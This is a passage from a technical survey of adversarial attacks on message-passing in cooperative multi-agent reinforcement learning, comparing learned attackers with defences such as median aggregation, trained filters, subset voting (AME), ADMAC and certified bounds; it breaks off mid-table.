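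The number of messages also affects how hard the attacker is to train. Yuan and colleagues let the attacker change the message on every link, and a team of 11 has 110 links. They used one virtual attacker per agent, each altering that agent's outgoing messages, and trained these attackers as a cooperating team. In both tasks they tried, this did more damage than training one network to control every link. An attacker against median aggregation needs to choose only one aggregate per receiver, which is a much smaller problem.

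### Receivers with memory

Many receivers use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The proofs above assume a policy without memory, but they still apply if the state includes the receiver's memory. An attacker who cannot see or reconstruct that memory has a harder learning problem.

When the receiver has memory, a series of false messages can cause harm that no single message could. In the earlier example of five distance reports, the honest median is 2.2 metres and one compromised sender can raise it to 2.3. Suppose the receiver keeps a running average, with 90% weight on its previous value and 10% on the new median, and brakes when this average is below 2.25. Starting from 2.2, one attacked step raises the average only to 2.21, so the receiver still brakes. An attacker that interferes only when the current box contains a harmful action would therefore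 never start. A trained attacker can learn to send seven false messages in a row, which is enough to stop the receiver from braking.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that memory alone gives little protection. Under the strongest attack, Ant's reward was higher with memory (−513 versus −872), but HalfCheetah's was lower (−886 versus −660). Memory helped more when the robots trained against a learned attacker, probably because they could use earlier observations to recognize false ones.

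### A learned filter and an attacker that adapts to it

In 2021, Xue and colleagues applied learned attacks to team messages. They first trained a team, then picked one agent at random and trained a network to generate false messages for it. The agent otherwise acted normally. They trained this network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change a policy.

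They attacked three communication methods:

- CommNet, which averages messages, in a version of Predator-Prey where at least two of three predators must catch a prey together. The attack reduced the team's return by 40%, or by 33% when failed catches carried a penalty. At the start of training, when the false messages were still close to random noise, the return had barely changed.
- TarMAC, which uses attention, in Traffic Junction. Success fell from 99.9% to 87.2% in the easy version and from 94.9% to 88.8% in the hard one.
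- NDQ, which learns to send short messages, in two StarCraft tasks. In one of them, a scout has to tell two fighters where the enemies are. The win rate fell sharply in both.

The defence is a filter with two parts. A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a reconstructor rewrites flagged messages before they reach the aggregator. During training, the detector receives the correct labels, and the reconstructor learns to reproduce the original messages. Replacing either part with a random choice made the defence much worse. With the full filter, TarMAC's success rate recovered to 96.4% and 93.2%, and CommNet's return came close to its original value.

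Xue and colleagues trained the filter against a fixed attacker, so it learned to stop that particular attacker. When they then froze the filter and trained the attacker again, CommNet's return fell by about 30% without the penalty and 20% with it, and the NDQ team also did much worse.

### Growing populations of attackers and defenders

Xue and colleagues responded by treating attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the team loses. The defender looks for a filter strategy $\zeta$ that does well against the best attacker $\xi$:

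$$\max_{\zeta}\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

R-MACRL keeps a population of filters and one of attackers. It plays every attacker against every filter, records the team's average return, and solves the resulting table for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixed strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. It then trains a new attacker against the mixture of filters and a new filter against the mixture of attackers, adds both to the populations, and repeats.

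Mixing filters can guarantee a higher expected return than using any single filter. Suppose filter A gives the team a return of 40 against the first attacker and 20 against the second, while filter B gives 24 and 36. The best single filter is B, which guarantees at least 24. A defender who uses A 37.5% of the time and B otherwise gets an expected return of 30 against either attacker. That guarantee covers only these two attackers, and a third could push the return below 30. The method searches for such an attacker by training one, so when it stops finding improvements, the defence may be good or the search may be poor.

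In the main experiments with one malicious agent, the mixture of filters raised expected returns by a modest 2% to 11% over a single trained filter. For CommNet, returns rose from 40.74 to 41.75 without the penalty and from 31.91 to 35.38 with it. Training a new attacker against the single filter had revealed its weakness, but the paper reports no such test for the final mixture. None of the paper's teams used a median or trimmed mean.

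### Learned attacks on robot messages

*Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) attacks robots that exchange 16-bit messages. The attacker records the team's observations, messages and actions, but does not know the policies or rewards and never interacts with the team during training. It trains a surrogate policy to imitate each robot, and gives itself a higher reward in situations where the surrogates assign lower probability to the recorded actions. It then trains a critic on the recordings and uses the critic to learn which bits to flip.

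Flipping a bit has no useful derivative, so Wu and colleagues write the altered bit as

$$m'=\delta(1-m)+(1-\delta)m,$$

where $m$ is the original bit and $\delta$ is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. Treating $\delta$ as a continuous number gives a derivative of 1 or −1, which the attacker can use to train its network through the surrogates. A penalty on $\delta$ keeps the number of flips low. In a capture task, this formula led to flips in 7.5% of the bits, compared with 38.7% when the network wrote the whole message itself.

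The attack was tested on two pursuit tasks and one in which a speaker tells a listener where to go. In simulation, the learned attack did more harm in all three tasks than flipping the same number of bits at random. On small physical robots, the average number of contacts with the target was 0.29, 0.20 and 0.34 for the three tasks under random flipping, and 0.05, 0.00 and 0.00 under the learned attack. The second task's 0.00 comes from the paper's results for individual robots, because the main table repeats the first task's learned-attack results for the second. Each physical test had only three episodes.

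In the capture task, the attacker could alter the messages from all three senders. A majority vote on each bit would offer no protection against that, but it would severely restrict an attacker who controlled only one sender, who could change the voted bit only where the other two disagreed. Wu and colleagues tested no defences, but they suggest adding a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones is even or odd. An attacker who knows about the parity bit could evade it by flipping an even number of bits.

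### Transfer to other teams

An attack that works on a surrogate has to transfer to the real team. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that transfer is harder for messages than for ordinary inputs when agents share the internal features of their networks. Two networks can represent the same object with different numbers, so the attacker first has to align their representations. A white-box attacker with a copy of the receiver avoids this problem. The paper also found that the attack weakened as the number of honest agents increased.

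*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) describes an attack that needs no surrogate policy. The attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then perturbs the observations to make the predictions as wrong as possible, which leaves the agents with conflicting views of the same situation. In several of 22 tasks, this did at least as much damage as an attack that imitated the agents. The attack alters sensor readings, not messages, but an attacker who could alter both might use it to spread the honest messages apart, which would widen the reachable box of a median.

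### Does training against attackers stop a new one?

Zhang and colleagues tested this on single agents. They trained the agent and attacker in alternation, then attacked the finished agent with hundreds of new attackers. For an Ant agent with memory, alternating training raised the reward under the strongest attack from −513 to 716, compared with 5,612 without an attack. Most of the improvement came from combining this training with a penalty for large changes in action when the observation changes only slightly, which raised the reward to 3,765.

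Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test on teams. They compared teams trained in the ordinary way, against random noise, against one learned attacker and its earlier versions, and against a population of 20 learned attackers selected partly for behaving differently from one another. The table gives the teams' success rates under learned attackers they had not met in training. In Hallway, agents must reach a goal at the same time, and in Gold Panner, the agent that sees the gold must tell the others where it is.

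| Task | Ordinary | Random noise | One attacker | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two corridors | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Hallway, three corridors | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| StarCraft, scout and two fighters | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| StarCraft, scout and ten fighters | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gold Panner, four regions | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Gold Panner, nine regions | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

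Training on noise prepared the team poorly for a learned attack. In Hallway with three corridors, the noise-trained team succeeded every time under random noise but only 13% of the time against the new attackers. Training against a population of attackers worked at least as well as training against a single attacker in every task, but it took longer. In Gold Panner with four regions, it took about five days, compared with 30 hours for a single attacker and nine hours for ordinary training.

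The new attackers may have been fairly weak. Yuan and colleagues produced them with the same method they used for training, took them from early and late stages, and averaged the results over all 20. The paper doesn't say whether each defended team faced attackers trained specifically against it. In Hallway with three corridors, the team trained against one attacker did better under attack (0.88) than without it (0.67). An attacker trained against that team could at least have learned to leave the messages unchanged, so these attackers were probably not well adapted to it, although results varied widely between runs.

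Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, retested R-MACRL and proposed a successor, DMAC. In DMAC, an attacker learns which links to cut, with a penalty for cutting too many, and the team then trains with those links missing. The final test uses false messages instead of cut links. In a StarCraft task with nine agents, a learned attack reduced the win rate from 81.2% to 27.8%. R-MACRL raised it to 33.2% and DMAC to 60.4%. Across four tasks and two communication methods, R-MACRL added 0.3 to 9.7 percentage points under the learned attack, and DMAC added 25 to 36. Teams trained with DMAC still did 21 to 27 points worse under attack than without one.

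These results come from the developers of a competing method, and the learned attack may not have been strong. In Traffic Junction, one undefended team had a success rate of 45.8% under the learned attack and 43.6% under random messages, which suggests that the attacker's training had not found the worst case. Ma and colleagues also say the DMAC team faced "the same attack" as the undefended one, so it is unclear whether they retrained the attacker for each defence. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, warn that teams trained against perturbed observations often overfit to those perturbations. An attacker trained against the finished team could therefore do considerably better.

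DMAC's effect on communication could help teams that take a median of their messages. In the StarCraft task, DMAC nearly doubled the use of the least-used link and slightly reduced the use of the busiest one. A median discards a lone warning, so several agents need to report the same danger. Training with missing links gives them an incentive to do so. If it also makes their messages more alike, the attacker's box will shrink.

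## Can a guarantee hold whatever messages the attacker finds?

The damage from a learned attack is a lower bound on the worst case. A certificate gives an upper bound by proving that no allowed attack can push an action or a reward outside a stated range. A receiver can get a certificate by checking its policy over every aggregate that honest messages could have produced, or by running the policy on many small groups of messages and combining the resulting actions. Both methods need an upper limit on the number of compromised senders.

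### A bounded aggregate can still cause a bad action

A median keeps each entry of the aggregate within the range of the honest values. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (2023) calls this property box validity, because the result lies inside the smallest box that contains all the honest vectors. The policy may still choose a bad action for some aggregates in that box. In the two-number example, the attacker moved the median from $(2,1)$ to $(1,0.5)$, which is still inside the box, and the receiver stopped when it should have kept going.

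A stricter aggregator doesn't solve this, because an aggregate can lie in the convex hull of the honest messages and still be harmful. A guarantee about the action therefore has to take the policy into account. Vaidya and Garg's rule keeps the aggregate in the honest messages' hull despite up to $f$ false messages. It forms every group that leaves out $f$ messages and picks a point that lies in the hulls of all the groups. At least one group is entirely honest, so the point lies in the honest messages' hull. But if one honest message is $(7,0)$ and both compromised senders copy it, every group contains $(7,0)$, so the rule may return $(7,0)$, which makes the receiver stop.

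### Checking the policy over a box

The receiver does not know which messages are false, but it can work out where the median would have been without them. Take one entry, with $n$ received values (an odd number) sorted as $y_{(1)}\le\dots\le y_{(n)}$, and let $k=(n+1)/2$. If at most $b<n/2$ values are false, the median $z^*$ that honest sending would have given satisfies

$$y_{(k-b)}\le z^*\le y_{(k+b)}.$$

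At least $k+b$ received values are at most $y_{(k+b)}$. Replacing the false values with honest ones removes at most $b$ values from this group, so at least $k$ remain and the new median is at most $y_{(k+b)}$. The lower bound follows in the same way.

Doing this for every entry gives a box that contains both the median the receiver computed and the one it would have computed without an attack. If the policy picks the same action everywhere in the box, the false messages have not changed the action. For a trimmed mean with $t\ge b$, the receiver gets the lower bound by averaging $y_{(r-b)}$ over the ranks $r$ from $t+1$ to $n-t$, and the upper bound by averaging $y_{(r+b)}$ over the same ranks.

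With $n=7$ and $b=2$, the box runs from the second to the sixth smallest received value in each coordinate. If both compromised senders in the two-number example send $(-5,-5)$, the receiver stops. The received values are then −5, −5, 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7 for $x$ and −5, −5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.6 and 2 for $y$, so the box is $[-5,6]\times[-5,1.6]$. The margin $0.1x+2y-1.5$ ranges from −12 to 2.3 over this box, so the receiver cannot certify its decision.

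The receiver can obtain a certificate when its teammates agree more closely. Suppose the seven values of $x$ are 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 6 and 7, and those of $y$ are 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1.1 and 1.2. The lowest margin in the box is then $0.1\times1+2\times0.9-1.5=0.4$, which is positive, so the receiver can certify that it should keep going.

An attacker can often prevent this. If two of seven messages carry very low values, they take the two lowest ranks. The box starts at rank two, so the attacker can move its lower end as far down as the message format allows. The attacker can do this in general when $b\ge(n+1)/4$. The receiver then needs a fallback, such as acting on its own observation, and the attacker can force the receiver to use it. With nine messages and $b=2$, the box starts at rank three and always stays within the honest range.

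A narrower box would be easier to certify. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* defines a "locally trusted box", which drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values in each entry and always lies within the honest range. However, it may exclude the median that would have resulted if every sender had been honest. In the attack with $(-5,-5)$, this box runs from 0 to 2 for $x$. If the compromised senders would otherwise have sent 6 and 7, the honest median is 6, which is outside this box but at the upper end of the wider box from −5 to 6.

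### Bounding the outputs of a network

For a linear policy, the receiver only has to check the worst corner of the box. For a neural network, a common method is interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) sets out the steps. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, a linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $\beta$ gives

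$$c'=Wc+\beta,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, can simply be applied to both ends of each interval. The receiver's own observation is known exactly, so its half-width is zero. The action is certified if the lower bound on its score exceeds the upper bound on every other action's score. Bounding the difference between two scores directly gives a tighter result.

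The bounds are loose because the method treats units as if they vary independently. If two units both compute $z$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But for $z$ between 0.5 and 1.6, the method gives a range of −1.1 to 1.1. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) gives an example with a two-layer network, where any value below zero means the decision is safe. The true maximum is −0.3, but the interval bound is 0.6, so the method can't certify the decision even though it is safe.

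A failed check therefore does not mean that a harmful aggregate exists, as *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) also explains. The receiver can search for one by running projected gradient descent over the same box, but if the search finds nothing, a harmful aggregate may still exist. Splitting the box into smaller ones tightens the bounds, but halving the range of every entry in an eight-number message produces 256 boxes.

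### Certificates for small changes to messages

*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses interval bounds to train communicating agents. The attacker can alter every message but change each number by at most $\epsilon$. The method, CroMAC, encodes each message as a normal distribution and averages the means, giving more weight to messages with low variance.

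During training, CroMAC also encodes the full state of the environment, which the agents cannot see once deployed. It uses interval bounds to find how far each action's value can move when this encoding changes slightly, and penalizes overlap between the chosen action's range and the ranges of clearly worse actions. It then trains the combined message to match the state encoding.

The guarantee therefore has two gaps. The bounds on the values apply to the encoded state, which the combined message only approximates. The size of the disturbance, $\kappa\epsilon$, is also tuned ($\kappa=3$ worked best in one task), so it is not a proven limit on how far altered messages can move the combined one. CroMAC is better described as training that uses certificates than as a certificate for the deployed team. A designer could still adapt the penalty to a median layer by calculating the box from the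 messages at each training step and penalizing overlap within it.

Another kind of certificate comes from randomized smoothing. The agent adds random noise to its input many times and takes the most common decision. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, certified teams of two and four agents this way. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the idea to what language-model agents hear from their neighbours. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top decision has probability at least $p_A$ and any other at most $p_B$, the decision withstands any change of Euclidean length below

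$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

This guarantee suits small disturbances better than compromised senders. If a message consists of eight numbers between −1 and 1, a compromised sender can change it by a Euclidean distance of up to 5.7. With $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, covering that change requires noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4, which is more than the full width of each number's range. Few messages would remain useful under so much noise.

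### Voting over subsets of messages

The Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, allows for arbitrary false messages and aggregates actions instead of messages. In training, each agent learns a base policy that reads its own history and a random subset of $k$ messages. Here $k$ is the subset size, not the rank of the median. After deployment, the agent runs this policy on every possible subset of $k$ messages. It then takes the most common action if actions are discrete, or the median of each coordinate if they are continuous. Only one network needs training, and each agent in a team of nine needs 28 forward passes per decision when $k=2$.

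In a team of $N$ agents, the receiver gets $N-1$ messages, of which up to $C$ are false. A subset is clean if it contains no false message. There are $\binom{N-1-C}{k}$ clean subsets out of $\binom{N-1}{k}$. The guarantee for discrete actions requires the winning action's vote count $u$ to exceed the number of contaminated subsets:

$$u>\binom{N-1}{k}-\binom{N-1-C}{k}.$$

Contaminated subsets alone can't cast that many votes, so at least one clean subset must have voted for the winner. The receiver can check this condition at every step by counting votes.

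For continuous actions, more than half of the subsets must be clean:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k}>\frac12\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The median of each coordinate then lies between the smallest and largest values that clean subsets produce, because the contaminated subsets are a minority. Whether they are a minority depends only on the three numbers, so a designer can check this in advance. With $k=1$, the condition holds whenever fewer than half of the messages are false.

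The table shows the figures for a team of nine, where the receiver gets eight messages.

| False messages | Clean pairs, out of 28 | Votes needed with $k=2$ | Largest $k$ for the median condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 19 | 1 |

With two false messages and $k=2$, 15 of the 28 pairs are clean, so the median condition holds, and the winner of a vote needs more than 13 votes to be certified. If all clean pairs agree, the attacker cannot prevent the certificate. With three false messages, only 10 pairs are clean and the median condition fails. A winner with 19 votes would still have the support of at least one clean pair, but the clean pairs cannot supply 19 votes on their own, so the attacker can always prevent the certificate.

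### How a poor action can win a certified vote

The vote guarantees that some clean pair suggested the chosen action, which is much weaker than guaranteeing the action the agent would have taken without an attack. The condition holds when 15 pairs are clean and 13 are contaminated, because the clean pairs outnumber the contaminated ones. Suppose 13 of the clean pairs favour a safe action and two favour a dangerous one. If the attacker finds two false messages that make all 13 contaminated pairs choose the dangerous action, that action wins by 15 votes to 13.

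A white-box attacker who sees the honest messages can search directly for such coordinated voting, which Sun and colleagues consider uncommon because attackers rarely know everything. For each candidate attack, the attacker can run the base policy on all thirteen contaminated pairs. Twelve of these pairs combine one false message with one honest one, and the thirteenth contains both false messages.

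A receiver could require the winner to lead by more than 26 votes. Two false messages can change 13 votes, and each changed vote can alter the lead by two, so a lead that large proves that the attack did not change the winner. With 28 votes, the vote would have to be unanimous. This would give the same kind of guarantee as the box check, but it would probably hold at few steps.

The reward guarantee has the same weakness. If the conditions hold at every step, the total reward under attack is at least the lowest the base policy could get from clean messages with the worst choice of subsets. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating this minimum by running the base policy during training, but random runs are unlikely to reach it. If two of the 28 pairs lead to a harmful action at each of five critical steps, about one random run in 540,000 includes that action all five times, while an attacker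 who can give it a majority causes it every time.

### Mixed actions and weak reward bounds

With continuous actions, the median can combine parts of different plans. Suppose a car has to avoid an obstacle. Eight clean pairs suggest braking and staying in lane, while seven suggest keeping speed and swerving. If the 13 contaminated pairs suggest keeping speed and staying in lane, the median action is to keep speed (20 pairs to 8) and stay in lane (21 to 7), and the car hits the obstacle. Each coordinate lies within the clean range, so the certificate holds even though no clean pair suggested this action.

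Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an action within the clean range can be unsafe. They expect it to be reasonable in many practical tasks and give the example of driving at 45 mph when clean messages suggest 40 or 50. To account for exceptions, their reward bound includes two measures of how much actions within the range can differ. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest difference in immediate reward, $\epsilon_P$ the largest difference between the distributions of the next state, $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards, and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible size of the discounted total. The attack then reduces the total by at most

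$$\frac{\epsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

This bound is often too large to be useful. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the total discounted reward is at most 100. If both differences are only 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 100, the entire reward. In an environment without randomness, two actions that lead to even slightly different states have next-state distributions that don't overlap, so $\epsilon_P$ takes its maximum value of 2.

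### The cost of seeing only a few messages

A small subset leaves out information that the agent may need. If only one of eight teammates has seen a danger, its warning appears in seven of the 28 possible pairs. If two have seen it, the warning appears in 13 pairs, as many as two attackers can contaminate. A vote that safely ignores two attackers can therefore also ignore two honest teammates who know something the others don't. If three have seen the danger, the warning appears in 18 pairs.

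Larger teams can use larger subsets, but the number of subsets grows quickly. With 30 agents and three false messages, the median condition allows subsets of up to five messages, and there are 118,755 subsets of that size. Sun and colleagues therefore offer a version that samples subsets at random, but its guarantee holds only with a certain probability. They criticize an earlier method for image classifiers because such probabilities shrink over many time steps, and their sampled version has the same problem. If it samples 1,000 subsets, most of them will be free of false messages about 99.97% of the time. The chance that this holds throughout the 200 steps of a FoodCollector episode would be about 94%.

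They also propose removing suspicious messages before the vote. The receiver runs a base policy with $k=1$ on each message and flags those whose suggested actions are far from the median action. In the team of 30, correctly removing one of the three false messages would raise the largest subset size from five to eight. But if the filter removes an honest message instead, only 35% of the subsets of eight are clean and the guarantee fails. An attacker who knows the filter could try to cause this by choosing false messages whose suggested actions stay close to the median.

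## How do defences in communication benchmarks fare against fixed and adaptive attacks?

No published benchmark appears to test a median or trimmed mean in the message layer against fixed or adaptive attacks. Standen and colleagues' study, the newest on message attacks, covers only undefended teams. Researchers have tested other defences that vote over actions, rewrite or discount suspicious messages, or train the team under attack. These results are indirect evidence about a median, but they show how much a defence's score depends on the evaluators' choice of attacker.

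The Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), from Sun and colleagues, chooses the action by a vote across small subsets of the messages. Xue and colleagues use a trained filter that corrects suspicious messages. In ADMAC, from *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the receiver gives less weight to messages it judges unreliable. MA3C, from Yuan and colleagues, trains the team against a population of attackers. The table shows the strongest attacker in each study.

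| Defence | Attack | What the attacker knew | Fitted to the defended team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AME | learned false messages | its own observation and, in training, the victim's reward | yes |
| Message filter | learned false messages | the merged message it received and the message it was about to send | only after a second round of training |
| ADMAC | five gradient steps | the receiver policy | unclear whether it took the weights into account |
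| MA3C | 20 learned attackers | each sender's observation and, in training, the team's reward | unclear |

### AME in its developers' tests

Sun and colleagues tested AME in FoodCollector and in a second task, InventoryManager. In the second task, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers, and each buyer orders from a random distributor at every step. A distributor sees only its own orders, about 30 per step, so the others' figures help it estimate demand. Its reward is

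$$r_i=-\lVert\max(I_i+a_i,0)-d_i\rVert_2,$$

where $I_i$ is its stock of each product, $a_i$ the amounts it adds or discards, and $d_i$ the demand.

The attacks target one victim and replace the messages from one, two or three senders. The fixed attacks are those from the first section, plus one for InventoryManager that mirrors the true figures around their average. If a distributor received orders for 18, 8 and 4 units, swapping high and low gives 4, 8 and 18, while mirroring gives 2, 12 and 16. A random permutation of three different figures leaves them unchanged one time in six, so some of these attacks are very mild.

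Sun and colleagues trained the adaptive attacker with the same algorithm and settings as the agents. In FoodCollector, this took 500 rounds of 4,000 steps, or two million steps in total. They treat this attacker as a worst case, although it has no access to the honest messages or the receiver's parameters.

The paper shows the rewards only in plots. Undefended agents lost a large part of their reward under attack, and against strong learned attackers they sometimes did worse than an agent that never communicated. With one or two false senders, AME's reward was close to its reward without an attack, for both fixed and learned attacks. With three, where the guarantee no longer holds for pairs of messages, AME still did better than the other methods.

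These are good results, but the learned attacker was weaker than a white-box attacker could be. In InventoryManager, its network outputs three shares that add up to one and multiplies them by the number of orders the sender actually received. A sender with 30 orders can report 30, 0 and 0, but not 30, 30 and 30. This restriction would also weaken an attack on a median, because the attacker could not push all three entries up at once and so could not reach every corner of the box.

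A vote also makes learning harder. If two false senders change some votes but not the winner, the victim acts as before and the attacker's reward gives it no information about which messages came close. An attacker who knows the base policy $\hat\pi$ and sees the honest messages can avoid this problem by searching directly for the coordinated votes described in the previous section. It picks a harmful action $a'$ and looks for false messages $\hat m$ that make every contaminated pair vote for it:

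$$\max_{\hat m}\sum_{S\ \text{contaminated}}\log\hat\pi\big(a'\mid\tau,\hat m_S\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the receiver's history and $\hat m_S$ is the pair of messages in subset $S$. The sum has a useful gradient even when the vote count has none. The attacker then counts the real votes and tries another action if the attack failed. None of the studies compared here reports such an attack.

One of Sun and colleagues' own experiments suggests that AME's success comes partly from reading fewer messages, and not only from the vote. The experiment reduced the number of message pairs AME used, out of 28 possible, until it used a single random pair per step, which leaves no vote. AME's reward under attack fell but was still much higher than the undefended agent's. With two false messages among eight, a random pair contains neither of them 54% of the time, while the undefended policy reads both at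 every step.

Training the agent and a learned attacker in alternation, one of the most common defences, did not help in these tests. Sun and colleagues suggest three reasons: the team is large, the agent doesn't know which messages are false, and the false messages differ greatly from the original ones. The last reason is consistent with the better results of Yuan and colleagues, whose attackers could change each message only by a limited amount. Yu and colleagues also found that this kind of training helped against strong attacks, though it slightly reduced performance when there was no attack.

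### A message layer that takes the mean

A third experiment by Sun and colleagues comes closest to testing a statistical aggregator, because each undefended agent's policy takes as input the mean of the messages it receives. Nine agents classify a handwritten digit together. Each sees a 5-by-5-pixel patch of a 28-by-28-pixel image, moves the patch five times, and sends the other eight a learned message of 32 numbers. The attacker replaces some of the messages that each agent receives, with every number limited to between −3 and 3.

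A few random false messages did only moderate harm, but performance fell clearly when six of the eight messages were random. Learned false messages did much more damage. AME, whose base policy reads two messages at a time, held up well against both kinds.

Random messages are a weak test of a mean because their contributions often partly cancel, both between messages and across entries. Two false messages out of eight can contribute up to $2\times3/8=0.75$ to each entry, but if their values are uniformly random, their contribution has a standard deviation of only 0.31. Suppose a linear policy gives each of the 32 entries a weight of 1 or −1. An attacker who knows the signs can change the margin by $32\times0.75=24$, while the random contribution has a standard deviation of about 1.7.

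The difference between the fitted and random attacks is larger for longer messages, because the fitted attack's effect grows with the number of entries, while the random attack's effect grows only with the square root of that number. A median has the same weakness if the policy is roughly linear, because the attacker can choose the harmful end of the interval for each entry separately.

### ADMAC and the weights it gives to messages

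Yu and colleagues start from the idea that a receiver can sometimes check a message against information it already has. If a teammate reports a target in a place the receiver has just searched, the message is probably false. A median does not use this evidence, because it is computed from the messages alone.

An ADMAC receiver forms a preference for each action from its own history $h$, then adds a weighted preference for each message:

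$$v=f_{\text{own}}(h)+\sum_j w(m_j)\,f_{\text{msg}}(o,m_j).$$

Here $o$ is the receiver's observation, $v$ contains one number per action, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. A separate network, the reliability estimator, produces the weight $w(m_j)$, which lies between 0 and 1. This structure keeps the effect of each message separate. If a message favours one action most, giving it more weight always makes that action more probable.

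In training, the team first learns its task without attacks. Yu and colleagues then collect about 300,000 messages, some original, some random and some altered by one gradient step. They label a message reliable if it gives an above-average preference to the best action, meaning the one the receiver would most likely choose without an attack. Finally, the estimator learns to predict these labels. A false message can count as reliable if it happens to support the best action, and an honest one can count as unreliable.

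The tests use teams of five in FoodCollector, Predator-Prey and Treasure Hunt, where each agent knows where its own treasure is but needs a teammate to collect it. At every step, the attacker alters each message with a certain probability, using one of four methods:

- adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5;
- drawing ten random messages and keeping the most harmful;
- taking one gradient step that moves every number by 1;
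- taking five gradient steps of 0.3 each.

The last three try to make the receivers' preferred action less probable. In Standen and colleagues' traffic tests, attacks with this untargeted aim often changed actions without doing much harm.

Yu and colleagues trained five teams per setting, ran 500 test episodes and measured how many steps the teams needed to finish. ADMAC did best overall. Most of its robustness came from the reliability estimator. An artificial version that always had the right label did even better, so better estimates would improve the defence further.

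An attack could be much stronger than the ones tested. If 1% of all messages would cause a harmful action, ten random draws have only about a 10% chance of including one. Five gradient steps of 0.3 can move a number in a message by at most 1.5, while valid values can be 2 apart. The test attacks also resemble those in the estimator's training data, which includes random messages and gradient steps with the same aim. So although Yu and colleagues say that ADMAC has no prior information about the test attacks because they use different calculations, the tests provide little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar attack.

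It is also unclear whether the gradients pass through the reliability weights. Let $g(m)$ be how strongly a false message $m$ favours a harmful action. Its effect on the receiver is $w(m)g(m)$, which has the gradient

$$\nabla(wg)=w\,\nabla g+g\,\nabla w.$$

An attack that treats the weight as fixed leaves out the second term, which points towards messages that look more reliable.

Suppose the receiver prefers going to stopping by a margin of 1 before it counts the false message, and the attacker can send one of two messages. The first favours stopping by 4 but gets a weight of 0.1, so it reduces the margin by 0.4 and the receiver keeps going. The second favours stopping by 1.5 but gets a weight of 0.9, so it reduces the margin by 1.35 and the receiver stops. An attacker who ignores the weights would send the first message and fail.

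Yu and colleagues note that ADMAC becomes less robust when messages are likely to contain information that no other agent has, since the receiver then has little to check them against. A white-box attacker could look for false claims that are hard to check, such as a report of a target in an area the receiver has not yet visited.

The tests of AME in the same paper are even harder to interpret. A small change to a message usually changes no votes, so the gradient of the vote count is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the sign of this gradient would leave the message unchanged. The paper doesn't explain how the gradient attacks worked on AME, though they may have used the base policy's probabilities instead. Yu and colleagues left AME out of a second set of attacks, which maximize the change in the action probabilities, because that objective does not apply to AME.

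### Why AME does poorly without an attack

Yu and colleagues found that AME did badly even when nobody altered any messages. They explain that a vote protects agents from a few false messages but also keeps them from using information that only one teammate has.

This problem is worse in small teams. In a team of five, a receiver gets four messages, and AME allows at most one of them to be false. If the receiver reads messages in pairs, three of the six possible pairs contain the false message, which is too many for the median version of the guarantee. Reading one message at a time satisfies the condition, but then, if only one agent knows where the food is, it gets just one vote in four. The attacks also exceeded AME's limit of one false message. If each message is false with probability 0.3, at least two of the four are false 35% of the time.

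Yuan and colleagues tested AME on six tasks. Their attackers altered the messages on every link by a limited amount, which again violates AME's assumptions. The table compares AME's success rates with those of undefended teams.

| Task | Undefended: no attack | Random noise | Learned attack | AME: no attack | Random noise | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two corridors | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
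| Hallway, three corridors | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| StarCraft, scout and two fighters | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| StarCraft, scout and ten fighters | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Gold Panner, four regions | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
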